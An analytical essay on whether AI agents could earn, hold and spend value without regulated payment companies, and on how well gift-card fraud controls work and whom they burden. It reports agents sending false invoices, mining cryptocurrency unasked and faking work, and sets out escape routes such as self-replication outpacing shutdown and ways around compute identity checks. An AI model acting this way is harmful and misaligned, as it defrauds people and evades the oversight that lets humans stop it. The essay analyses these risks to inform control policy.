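An agent that buys a $35 book through Link spends its owner's money with her bank's permission. To do without regulated payments, an agent would have to earn something itself, keep it somewhere and spend it on whatever keeps it running. Anyone who says this is possible could be making one of three claims:

- No regulated company takes part at any point between earning and spending.
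- No regulated company has the agent as its customer.
- No regulated company can link the activity to a responsible person.

Almost no agent is itself a bank's customer, but this means very little. When an agent buys a book, the bank's customer is the agent's owner, who is easy to find.

Exchanges with no regulated company involved are less common, but they are no cause for concern either. The two neighbours who swapped a laptop repair for a translation did so without one, and each can find the other if something goes wrong.

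The claim that no responsible person can be identified matters most to someone trying to stop a harmful agent. It is also the hardest to establish, because a single record from any stage can disprove it. Unregulated companies keep records too, so the company that sells an agent computing time might know who runs it even if the bank does not.

### One real swap

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each got a computer, a bank account holding $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, set up a service that audits public software projects. It gave a developer a free audit, and in exchange he recommended the service on the social network X.

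No money changed hands in the swap, so no regulated company took part in it or had the agent as a customer. But Bottleneck Labs is easy to identify as responsible, because it had arranged the bank accounts, supplied the computers and paid for the models. The agent also still depended on Bottleneck Labs' money, because it couldn't buy more model use with a recommendation.

### The three claims at each stage

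| Stage | Can it happen without a regulated company? | Is the agent a regulated company's customer? | Can a regulated company name a responsible person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Yes, if the customer pays in goods, services or computing time | No; if the customer buys a gift card to pay with, the bank's customer is the buyer | It can name the buyer, but not necessarily whoever runs the agent |
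| Holding | Yes, with an unredeemed store card code or a compute credit | No | Usually not, though the issuer may have a name |
| Transfer | Yes, if a code passes directly between two holders | No; a licensed exchange needs a person or company as its customer | Yes, if the value goes through a licensed exchange |
| Exit | Yes, for the issuer's goods or computing time; rarely for money | No; a bank account belongs to a person or company | Usually, once money reaches a bank account |

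An agent cannot become a customer at any stage, whether earning, storing or spending, because it has no legal identity. The other answers depend on the route and on where the chain of transactions is taken to begin. A firm that pays an agent in computing time, for example, probably bought its servers through a bank. Every chain includes a bank if traced back far enough, so the claim that no regulated company takes part only makes sense for the agent's own dealings.

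Someone else also has to pay for an agent's first hours of computing, because the agent hasn't earned anything yet. The record of the payment could identify that person long after the agent starts supporting itself.

### A budget for an independent agent

An agent can keep going only if its revenue, after losses, covers its running cost:

*R*(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) ≥ *C*

Here *R* is revenue over some period (such as a month); *d* is the conversion discount; *f* is the share lost to cancelled balances or fraud; and *C* is what the agent spends on models, servers and tools.

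Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month in gift cards and has to exchange them for something it can use. At a 30 percent discount, it gets $700. If it loses a tenth of that to frozen balances and dishonest buyers, it has $630 left to cover its running costs for the month. To keep operating, it has to earn about $1.59 in gift cards for every dollar of those costs.

The $1,000 and the 10 percent are assumptions. The 30 percent comes from the Chen case, where fraudsters sold Walmart card numbers for about 70 percent of face value. An honest seller might get a better price, though an anonymous one may have trouble proving its honesty. The other cases below each change one or two of these numbers.

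| Case | *R* (assumed) | *d* | *f* (assumed) | Left for running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards at the Chen price | $1,000 | 30%, from a documented market | 10% | $630 |
| Customer pays in computing time the agent can use | $1,000 | 0%, assumed | 10% | $900 |
| Roblox's official cash-out rate in 2024 | $1,000 | 65%, from a documented market | 10% | $315 |
| Compute credit sold at a typical relay price | $1,000 | 85%, from a documented market | 10% | $135 |
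| More frozen balances | $1,000 | 30%, from a documented market | 40% | $420 |
| Half the revenue | $500 | 30%, from a documented market | 10% | $315 |

An agent that uses the compute credits it earns keeps almost seven times as much of their value as one that sells them, so the form of its earnings matters as much as the amount.

Running costs differ widely too. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a low-cost system that runs for about a dollar an hour, or $720 over 30 days. Bottleneck Labs' agents together used about $2,800 of model time in three days, even though most of them slept for most of the test. That is $133 a day for each agent, or $4,000 over 30 days. With the discount and losses of the first case, the low-cost system would need about $1,140 of revenue a month, and an agent like Bottleneck Labs' would need about $6,350.

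### Surviving a bad month

The condition describes an average, so an agent can meet it and still go broke. Suppose *f* is a 10 percent chance each month of losing the whole balance, rather than a steady monthly loss of 10 percent. The average loss is the same, but the agent has only a 28 percent chance of getting through a year without losing everything.

Results can also vary a lot without any cancellations. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 AI models ran simulated online shops, and ten of the 90 runs ended in insolvency. Those ten runs came from four models, including strong ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, finished with between $6,290 and $358,790, depending on the run. The simulation always gave the same result for the same actions, so these differences came from the models' decisions.

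A business normally keeps reserves to protect itself against bad months. But if an agent keeps its reserves in gift cards or credits, the more it saves, the more an issuer can cancel.

### The case for feasibility

Unlike a person, an agent has no rent or food to pay for, and most of its spending goes on computing. If it can work directly for computing time, it never has to turn a balance into money and so avoids the conversion discount. A firm with spare servers might let an agent run overnight in return for sorting its support emails, which would require an agreement between them but no bank or gift card.

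An agent could also stop running while it waits for profitable work, since a stopped agent costs little more than storage. A person with bills to pay cannot do this. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow field, or some of the time. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents slept for over 40 hours in a row, which saved money but didn't help it find customers.

AI models are getting better at paid work. METR, an independent evaluator, rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. In METR's original results, that time doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some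 abilities are still growing exponentially.

Agents' results on freelance work have also improved. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that professionals had completed on the freelance platform Upwork. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The highest success rate for any agent rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

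### Can an agent make a profit on freelance work?

An agent that succeeds on 16 percent of projects may still lose money. The projects in the index were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each on average. If an agent took on projects at random and clients paid only for acceptable work, a 16.1 percent success rate would earn it about $97 per attempt. The tested agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, could spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time, it would lose an average of about $53 per attempt, before any discount or cancelled balance.

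This is a rough estimate, because the accepted projects may not have been of average value and $150 was a limit, not the average cost. The next two models had a limit of $50 per project. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 would earn about $50 per attempt and roughly break even, while GPT-5.5 would earn about $38 and lose about $12.

An agent that could choose its projects well would have a much better chance of covering its costs. If each project paid $600 and each attempt cost $150, it would break even by succeeding once in four attempts. But it would have to recognise which jobs it could finish, and AI models still judge such work badly. ifeng reports that automated reviewers rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times as high as human reviewers did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the model itself.

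METR found the same weakness in judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing clients, setting prices and deciding whom to trust are probably more like these tasks than like coding. Still, success on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, so an estimate based on July's figures may soon be out of date.

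### What have agents earned?

Bottleneck Labs' seven agents earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and spent about $360 of their $2,100, on top of the model costs. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier test by the company, in which an agent took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours, made no new revenue and lost $447.

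Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days, so these results don't prove much about the long run. Longer attempts provide little evidence. Running Unattended, a business that an AI operates in public, has 60 days to turn $100 into $10,000 and had earned nothing by the end of its second day. Another AI-run business, mentioned in its log, was still reporting no revenue after about 200 days.

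The market for services that agents buy is also small. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* found 96,056 services with measurable use in the 30 days to 2 December 2026. At list prices, all their calls were worth $74,931, or 78 cents per service. Three services accounted for three quarters of the total, and the rest averaged 19 cents each. Actual receipts may differ from these list-price figures, which also leave out work that agents do for people on ordinary platforms. Even so, an agent that relied on selling small services to other agents would probably not cover a day's running costs.

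Some of the agents may have turned to dishonest methods because they failed to earn honestly. After its emails stopped getting through, the Qwen agent sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs voided them all. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent aiming for steady revenue could drift into illegal activity if that pays better, and stolen money counts the same as earned money in the budget condition. But spam and false invoices make companies block accounts, so an agent that raises *R* this way is likely to raise *f* as well.

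### Why would anyone pay the agent?

An agent's customers can often buy access to the same AI models it runs on. If a shop owner can get a manual translated for a few dollars of compute credit, an agent can't charge her much more than that amount plus a small fee for saving her the trouble.

This is already happening to human freelancers. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork told investors AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. In 2025, the number of translation projects on Upwork fell by 20 percent and writing projects by 32 percent. Generative AI contracts grew by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, but average income per contract fell by 13 percent. Many customers evidently still want someone else to operate the AI, but they are paying less for that work.

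The same problem weakens the idea of working for computing time. The firm with spare servers could run its own copy of the model overnight and keep everything the copy produced. It would gain from hosting an independent agent only if the agent brought something a new copy lacked, such as a good reputation, private data or its own customers. An agent might build these up, but it would have to keep running long enough to do so.

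### Obstacles that remain after a sale

Even if an agent finds a customer, it still has to store what it earns, and most of these balances are held in accounts that require a person or company. The issuer can cancel the balance, and the agent would have trouble appealing. A human customer can complain, prove her identity or sue, but an agent would have to produce the person behind it to do the same.

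Barter has no issuer, but the other party may still fail to deliver. An agent can't sue if that happens, and if it asks the other party to deliver first, that party has just as much reason to distrust the agent.

Some needs also require money. Bottleneck Labs' agents paid for advertising and an email service, and an agent that held only compute credit could have bought neither. It might find somebody willing to swap, but it would face barter's matching problem for each thing it needed. An agent that does most of its work on one provider's computers needs less from anyone else, so it has a better chance of managing without regulated payments.

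### The "self-sovereign agent"

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that pays for its own operation and needs no people to keep it going. They describe four levels of independence. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing. An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its costs. At Level 3, it can also start copies of itself elsewhere, and its lineage survives if new copies appear faster than existing ones can be shut down. A Level 4 agent can also modify its own methods and code when conditions change.

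Their condition for Level 2 is:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

Expected revenue has to cover model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that finishes one job in six also has to pay for the five it doesn't finish. The condition doesn't include losses from conversion discounts or cancelled balances. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent receives cryptocurrency and spends it directly on computing, so these losses don't arise in the same way.

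Their most concrete example of earnings comes from a 2025 LinkedIn post. Its author, Benavides, reported that an AI agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post.

It is unclear whether the agent made a profit, because *Self-Sovereign Agent* doesn't say what it cost to run. At a dollar an hour, a week would have cost $168 and left $32 of the $200. With the 30 percent discount and 10 percent losses from the first case above, the $200 would have shrunk to $126, less than the $168 cost. If the agent had cost $133 a day to run, the average for Bottleneck Labs' agents, it would have lost over $700 that week.

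The money also came through a publishing platform, and such platforms normally pay a person or company. Nothing in the published description suggests that the agent held the $200 or used it to keep running. The case is weak evidence that an agent can fund itself, though it is decent evidence that an agent can produce something people will pay a little for.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. They cite the 2.5 percent success rate on freelance projects, which the July results have since exceeded. They also respond to several objections, arguing that high costs may delay self-funding agents but do not rule them out, and that control by cloud providers and governments affects how common such agents are but not whether they can exist.

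These replies are sound, but they show only that such an agent could exist, which is easy to show. A Level 2 agent on one rented server may be able to pay its bills, but its host can still shut it down, however much money it has. The argument that even a few such agents could matter a great deal, as early computer viruses did, assumes that they reach Level 3.

Computer viruses never had to cover their own costs, because they ran on other people's machines. An agent could conceivably do the same. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent under development at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. In effect, its developers paid for the computing. An agent that takes what it needs has no use for gift cards or barter, so a payment rule would not stop it.

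### Why does this literature turn to cryptocurrency?

Papers on self-funding agents cover cryptocurrency at length but hardly mention gift cards. Marino and Juels give four reasons cryptocurrency suits agents, and only part of one applies to gift cards.

No central company can freeze an ordinary cryptocurrency account or stop a payment from it, and payments are generally irreversible. Accounts carry no names, although payments are public. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, can hold a payment and release it automatically when the agreed conditions are met, so the two sides don't have to trust each other. This prevents some of the cheating that makes barter risky.

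An unredeemed gift card code may not be linked to a name, but its issuer can freeze it and only certain merchants accept it. Cryptocurrency works better for buying computing, since a growing number of AI and cloud services accept it, according to Qu and colleagues.

Xu (2026) adds in *The Agent Economy* that agents may need to make very small payments. An agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one use of a model, while card processors typically charge at least 30 cents per transaction. Compute credits can be used for amounts that small, but only between a customer and one provider. Xu sees cryptocurrency as a way for agents to pay for computing from what they earn, with no human holding the money.

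Cryptocurrency therefore comes closer than gift cards to avoiding regulated companies altogether. An agent that gets paid in cryptocurrency and spends it on servers may never need an exchange. But regulated companies still control many of the places where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze the coins they issue, which is one of the main drawbacks of gift cards. Marino and Juels accept that these controls and the public ledger make their concerns less serious, but argue that some users avoid the controls.

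Irreversible payments can also hurt the agent. Marino and Juels describe one agent that meant to send a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent into sending about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. A bank might have stopped or reversed either payment. In the budget condition, cryptocurrency lowers the part of *f* due to cancellation but may raise the part due to mistakes and theft.

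### Agents that live on speculation

The best-known agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets have made their money from tokens they promoted or issued, not by working. An agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke cryptocurrency until its holding was worth more than $1 million. Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, lets agents issue tokens to pay for their operation. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), a Spore.fun agent can produce two "children" once its token's market value is high enough. It "dies" if the value falls too low, and its remaining funds go to its parent.

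*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) treats Spore.fun as proof that agents whose survival depends on their income already exist. They do, but their revenue depends on buyers who hope a token's price will rise. That income is less stable than pay for translating manuals, and most buyers probably come for the novelty, which later agents won't have. Qu and colleagues say that most of these agents rely on one source of income, usually joke tokens, and are vulnerable to changes in platforms' policies.

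### Acting alone or with a human helper

A human helper removes most of the obstacles, because the helper can open a bank account, pass identity checks, sign contracts and sue a customer who doesn't pay. Running Unattended began with a person setting up the accounts and giving the AI a prepaid card. With a helper, the agent hardly needs gift cards or barter, since it can use the regulated system like any other business.

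But the helper can also be held responsible, because his name is on the account and the bank can give it to investigators. The agent is still not the bank's customer, but its money now passes through a regulated company.

Some people who help an agent know much less than others about what they are helping with. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, a bot check stopped the agent from posting on a patient support group's forum, so the agent emailed the group's founder, who agreed to post for it. He did a small favour for an app and had no control over the agent, so holding him responsible for the rest of its behaviour would make little sense. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people for physical tasks. A worker hired for one errand may know no more than the founder did.

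An agent would also have to trust its helper. If the earnings arrive in the helper's bank account, he can keep them, and an agent with no legal standing can't make him hand them over. A developer who launched the agent for profit has a reason to keep it running, but only while it makes money. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share their income with their developers, through either a common wallet or a kind of tax on each agent's surplus. Either arrangement gives the developer a reason to take part and leaves a payment trail that may lead back to him.

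In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil and Al Kafi (2026) propose making that link deliberate through a form of digital identity that cryptographically ties an agent's actions to an accountable person. It would help honest owners prove that an agent is theirs, but someone who wanted to avoid responsibility would have no reason to adopt it unless sellers required it.

An agent can also lose a human helper. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers agents that keep running after the people who launched them have died. Secure hardware can hold an agent's cryptographic keys so that nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them. Investigators might still identify that person from old payment records, but by then the person could be unable to stop the agent.

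## Which controls work, and whom do they burden?

In November 2018, Walmart, Target and Best Buy promised the attorneys general of New York and Pennsylvania that they would make their gift cards less useful to scammers. Target and Best Buy soon stopped letting customers buy one gift card with another, but Walmart allowed it until 2022. This difference in timing is the closest thing to an experiment in gift card controls, though its results are less clear than either Walmart or its critics suggest.

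### The 2018 agreement

The changes to gift card policies were voluntary and differed between retailers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Josh Shapiro Announces Nationwide Gift Card Policy Changes* (2018). The most common were lower limits on cards and transactions, more staff training, and restrictions on using a store's gift card to buy gift cards for brands such as iTunes and Steam, which scammers could resell.

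| | Best Buy | Target | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one card could hold | Cut from $2,000 to $500 | Unchanged | Cut from $1,000 to $500 |
| Buying other gift cards with the store's own | Ended soon after the agreement | Ended soon after the agreement | Allowed until 2022 |
| Reported scam losses on the store's cards, January to September 2021 | Not among the five largest brands | $35 million | $6 million |

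The card limits come from TribLive's *Changes to gift card policies meant to cut down on scams*, and the loss figures come from TechRadar's *Gift card scams could be the biggest Grinch this holiday season*, which summarises FTC data.

Walmart considered a ban but decided against it. Fred Helm, who worked in its investigations unit, told ProPublica that the company's business side had made the decision. Chen's laundering operation, which depended on using one gift card to buy another at Walmart, expanded in the following years. ProPublica counted at least 28 people convicted of moving a total of tens of millions of dollars in scam victims' gift card money through Walmart.

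Walmart did not answer ProPublica's questions about the agreement but pointed to the FTC figures in the last row, which show victims losing almost six times as much on Target's cards as on Walmart's. ProPublica objected, correctly, that the FTC had not accounted for card-for-card purchases. But Chen's victims bought Walmart cards, so any who named the brand in a report would be counted in Walmart's total. Walmart has a point, since Target's ban evidently did not deter scammers from using Target cards, perhaps because a thief could still spend them on electronics.

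The ban probably closed one laundering route at two chains, while Walmart left it open. The evidence that launderers moved to Walmart as a result is weaker, because Chen was already concentrating on Walmart before the agreement and the convictions partly reflect where investigators were looking.

Losses did not fall nationally either. According to the FTC, people reported losing $70.6 million through gift and reload cards in 2018, $100 million in 2019, $115.1 million in 2020 and $147.8 million in the first nine months of 2021. They might have lost more without the agreement, but all three chains changed several policies at about the same time, so there is no group of shops without the changes to compare them with.

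### Do controls just move the fraud elsewhere?

Scammers turned to gift cards partly because money transfers became harder to use. Under pressure from the FTC and the Justice Department, the money transfer company MoneyGram began suspending transfers at some Walmart stores in 2017. ProPublica reports that scammers then started telling more victims to buy gift cards. The share of scam victims who paid by gift card rose from 7 percent in 2015 to 26 percent between January and September 2018.

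The timing fits, but the 2015 figure predates the crackdown by two years, so some of the increase may have come earlier. Money transfers still accounted for the largest reported losses of any payment method in 2018, at $423 million, while payments by gift and reload card rose 95 percent, according to the FTC. Gift cards seem to have replaced some money transfers and added to the rest.

Something similar may have happened a few years earlier. In 2014 the prepaid card company Green Dot announced it would withdraw the version of MoneyPak that let anyone with the PIN move the money. Its chief executive, Steve Streit, said this would "completely eliminate" the opportunity for such scams, according to American Banker's *Green Dot CEO*. Two competitors, InComm and Blackhawk, also planned to drop their PIN products, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Committee To Focus On Prepaid-Card Scams*. Streit may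 have been right about MoneyPak, since victims would no longer have a PIN to read out. But callers could ask for a different card, and over the next three years many more victims paid with gift cards.

Scammers switch brands as well. By 2020 they had moved from Google Play and iTunes to eBay, according to the FTC, and in 2021 they preferred Target.

A control can still help if the alternative payment method is slower or less profitable for the scammer, but that method may be worse for the victim. Average losses are far higher by bank transfer than by gift card. Much of that gap reflects different scams and richer victims, but a shop that refuses to sell a gift card might still send some people to a Bitcoin ATM.

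### At the till

Lower card limits make a victim do more work and give staff more chances to intervene. One Pennsylvania resident lost $31,000 to a caller posing as a grandchild. Reaching that amount would take 16 cards at Best Buy's old limit and 62 at its new one. Walmart caps each purchase at four $500 cards, so the same loss there would take 16 purchases.

Scammers respond to purchase limits by sending victims to several shops. Among people who reported gift card losses to the FTC, the median loss rose from $700 in 2018 to $1,000 in the first nine months of 2021, despite the new limits. Staff also don't always apply the limits. An 82-year-old woman bought $14,000 of Walmart cards at two stores in Arkansas in 2022, and her son said employees had neither enforced the cap nor asked her about fraud. A till that automatically refused purchases over the limit would help when cashiers forget,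 but victims could still buy more cards at another shop.

Staff training relies more on judgement. Consumer Federation of America (2019) reported that Best Buy was teaching employees to recognise and talk to customers who might be buying cards for a scammer. The FTC thinks this matters because store staff are often the only people in a position to help. Scammers know this and coach victims on what to tell a cashier.

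Some training is also poor. Walmart cashiers who handle gift cards must score 100 percent on a computer-based test, but ProPublica found a copy online with the answers. Still, a sincere question from a cashier takes a few seconds and can break a scam caller's influence over a customer, so training seems worthwhile even without good figures on how many scams it stops.

### After the sale

Issuers can act on information that no cashier has. Walmart's freezing system, for example, relies on what Helm called "miles per hour", meaning how far and how fast a balance moves after the sale. Coaching the victim does not help a scammer get past this check. Waiting, or using the card nearer to where the victim bought it, might help, but both give the victim or the police more time.

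A grandmother in Pennsylvania who emails a card number to her grandson in Texas creates the same pattern as a scam victim. How much honest money a filter freezes for each stolen dollar it stops depends on how common fraud is. Americans load an estimated $570 billion a year onto gift and prepaid cards, according to the market research firm Javelin. The $212 million that people reported paying scammers by gift or reload card in 2024 is about 0.04 percent of that. Suppose a filter froze 90 percent of stolen money and wrongly froze 1 percent of honest money. It would freeze about $30 of honest money for every stolen dollar it froze. If actual losses were $3.2 billion, a rough estimate that allows for unreported scams, the ratio would be about two to one.

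An issuer can tolerate wrong decisions if it corrects them quickly, but Walmart has been slow to return money. Buyers of the cards behind the $4 million it gave the Secret Service waited more than four years. When ProPublica published its investigation, the company had returned none of the money it had frozen since 2017.

A delay before a new card starts working would be simpler. Chen's team emptied Christy Browne's cards within three hours, so a one-day delay would have given her a night to have doubts. The case for delays rests on timings like these, not on a trial. A scammer could keep a frightened victim quiet for a day, although some victims would surely talk to someone. The wait would affect people who use a card for groceries the day they buy it, but would hardly matter to those buying birthday presents.

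Refunds give the issuer a reason to prevent fraud, because the issuer bears the loss. In a 2023 lawsuit, San Francisco's city attorney accused InComm's card division of negligence for selling poorly protected cards and failing to refund customers whose cards thieves had drained, ProPublica reported. InComm denies the claims. Automatic refunds would also attract people who spend a card and then report it stolen. Asking for a receipt would stop some of them, but people who received the card as a gift often don't have one.

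### On platforms

Game companies and AI providers can ban transfers to make stolen value harder to sell, as Valve did with newly bought Counter-Strike keys. They can also cap how much an account may buy or spend. Sellers get around these rules by selling a whole account or access to one, and a cap on each account does little against someone with many accounts. Transfer bans also burden players who want to give away something they paid for, and firms whose unused credits expire because they can't pass them on.

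### State laws on packaging and theft

Maryland passed the first US law requiring secure packaging for most gift cards sold in person. Packaging must reveal tampering and hide the codes, shops must display a warning, and staff who regularly sell the cards need training, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Stopping Gift Card Scams*. The rules took effect in June 2025 for open-loop cards and October 2025 for closed-loop cards.

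Packaging makes card draining harder because a thief has to open and reseal the package without leaving marks. It doesn't prevent impostor scams, in which the victim opens the package. Skilled gangs can probably reseal some designs undetected. Before the Maryland rules took effect, a Texas investigator quoted in CBS News' *Nationwide gift card scam linked to fentanyl and human trafficking, DHS says* described workshops that resealed packages "to surgical precision".

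Manufacturers argued over how strict the packaging rule should be. InComm wanted to leave partly visible the activation code that a cashier scans to activate the card. Its own design prints that code across both the card and the package, so that moving either by a fraction of a millimetre stops the scanner from reading it. Ben Kramer, the state senator behind the bill, thought InComm was trying to defeat it. The final law allows visible activation codes if they make the packaging more secure, with oversight by the state attorney general's office. This seems a sensible compromise, since thieves would only have to learn to defeat one design if the law required one.

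Other states have focused on punishing thieves. An unactivated card has no balance, so someone who steals thousands of them may face little punishment under ordinary theft laws. In 2025 lawmakers in 11 states created a specific gift card fraud offence, according to ICSC's *States Look Ahead to 2026 to Strengthen Gift Card Fraud Protections* (2025). Minnesota House's *Organized retail theft statute expanded to include theft of gift cards* describes a similar change from August 2026, which covers stealing codes before a shop sells the card.

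Michigan followed in October 2026. WHMI's *Bills Cracking Down On Gift Card Fraud Signed Into Law* reports that the state's law covers stealing cards or card data, tampering with cards and using stolen data, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The law is in force, according to CBS News' *Stronger penalties for gift card fraud now in effect in Michigan*.

These laws should make it easier to convict people like Donghui Liao, the card drainer arrested in Florida. But gangs can replace the people they lose. Police in Pantego, Texas, caught a college student putting cards back on a pharmacy's shelves and concluded that he was at the bottom of the organisation. His employers may never enter a state that could prosecute them.

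### Would lower thresholds help?

Legislators could also lower the amounts at which US shops and card companies have to identify customers. Cutting the $2,000 limit for an exempt store card to $1,000 would probably change little, because most cards hold $500 or less. Lowering the $10,000 daily threshold for sellers to $2,000 would matter more, because it would then apply to many scam victims, who lost an average of $5,200 in 2024.

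An identity check on gift card buyers would record only the victim's name, so its benefit would come from interrupting the purchase, which staff can do without asking for identification. US rules already require staff to ask questions about suspicious money transfers but not about gift cards. In a 2025 settlement, Walmart agreed to pay $10 million and to act against money transfers induced by fraud, according to the FTC. Requiring staff to ask questions about large gift card purchases would be more useful than an identity check and less intrusive. An employer buying fifty $50 cards for staff would have to answer a question or two but not show identification.

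### Who bears the cost?

People without bank accounts have the most to lose from blunt restrictions. Streit (2014) told a Senate committee that Green Dot's network handled more than 40 million reloads in 2013, and that many of its customers used a prepaid card as their bank account. CBS News' *Beware fraudsters targeting the MoneyPak cash service* put MoneyPak's intended market at 34 million households with no bank account or only limited use of one. Green Dot's replacement for MoneyPak let customers swipe their card at a till, so most could still add cash, but it would have been less convenient for someone topping up a relative's card in another city.

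Identity checks also reduce people's privacy, including that of some of the people they are meant to protect. Even before the fraud, Browne avoided credit cards and digital payments because of privacy and security concerns. Making every gift card traceable to a named buyer would have taken away one of the few alternatives to cash that suited her, and it would not have identified the man on the phone.

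Small merchants pay more per card than large ones because a chain can spread the cost of new packaging over millions of cards, while a café may sell thirty a year. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson compared state laws and found no exemptions for shops that sell few cards or only their own. Maryland does let shops skip the special packaging for closed-loop cards kept where only employees can reach them, which suits a café with one counter.

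RILA, a trade association for large retailers, calls gift card fraud "the exception, not the rule" in *Protecting Your Gift Cards and Yourself from Scams*, which is true when fraud is measured in dollars. But in a 2022 AARP survey of about 2,000 adults, a quarter said they had given or received a card with no balance. Some of those cards may have had faulty activations, and the experiences could span many years. Even so, the problem affects far more people than the share of dollars suggests.

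Consumer advocates also have good reason to doubt that retailers will fix this on their own. Walmart earns money when it sells another company's card and when a customer uses one of its own. In the money transfer case, it argued that it was not responsible for protecting customers from other people's crimes. Kramer said he proposed Maryland's law because draining had gone on for years and the industry had not addressed it. Retailers have a stronger case when they object to particular designs, as InComm did, than when they oppose regulation altogether.

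### If the holder were an AI agent

Many of these controls are designed for a person in a shop. An agent that holds a code may have bought it online or received it as payment, without dealing with a cashier.

| Control | Effect on an agent that holds gift card codes |
|---|---|
| Staff training and warning signs | None, unless a person buys the cards for it in a shop |
| Secure packaging | None for emailed codes |
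| Limit on each card | Small, because software can manage many cards |
| Delay before first use | Small; an agent can wait, though it may need the money to keep running |
| Freezing suspicious balances | Large, whoever enters the code |
| Ban on buying one card with another | Moderate; the agent has to find a buyer or another use for the card |
| Ban on transfers | Moderate, if the platform can detect sales |
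| Criminal penalties | Only through the people who run or help the agent |

Controls applied when someone spends the balance remain the most effective, but they are also the most likely to burden an honest agent. A shopper's agent might buy a card at 3 am and redeem it four seconds later from a data centre in another state, which looks much like laundering. The FTC's committee on scams against older people recommends that card companies examine the digital signature of whoever tries to redeem a card and learn what normal redemption looks like. As more people use agents, the companies will have to update what they treat as normal or freeze many legitimate purchases. Letting owners register their agents would help, but those owners' cards would no longer be anonymous.

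### Check the card buyer or the compute customer?

The argument for checks when a card is sold is that they can prevent losses, which are well documented. A shop can question a frightened customer while she still has her money, but once the card is redeemed, the best outcome is a refund.

Identifying card buyers is a poor way to control agents. It would affect millions of people buying presents, and the buyer's name may reveal nothing about who runs the agent that ends up with the code. An agent could also bypass shops entirely by earning cryptocurrency or swapping its work for computing time.

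Compute providers are a better place to look for a harmful agent than shops selling gift cards. The agent has to run somewhere, so a check at the provider applies however it earned its money. There are also far fewer large AI and cloud companies than gift card sellers. A provider can see what an account is doing and shut it down, which stops the agent rather than just one of its payments.

Compute checks have serious gaps. Relay services kept reselling access to Claude after Anthropic began asking some users for identification, and thieves use stolen accounts whose owners may have passed every check. An agent can also run on a downloaded model on its owner's computer, where no provider can see it. The checks also burden honest developers, especially those who lack accepted documents or live in countries that providers do not serve.

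Providers could limit that burden by asking for identification only from accounts that use a lot of computing power or show signs of abuse. But small accounts would remain fairly anonymous, so someone could avoid identification by spreading an agent's work across many of them. Providers would have to look for linked accounts, much as card issuers look for linked redemptions, and would make some of the same mistakes.
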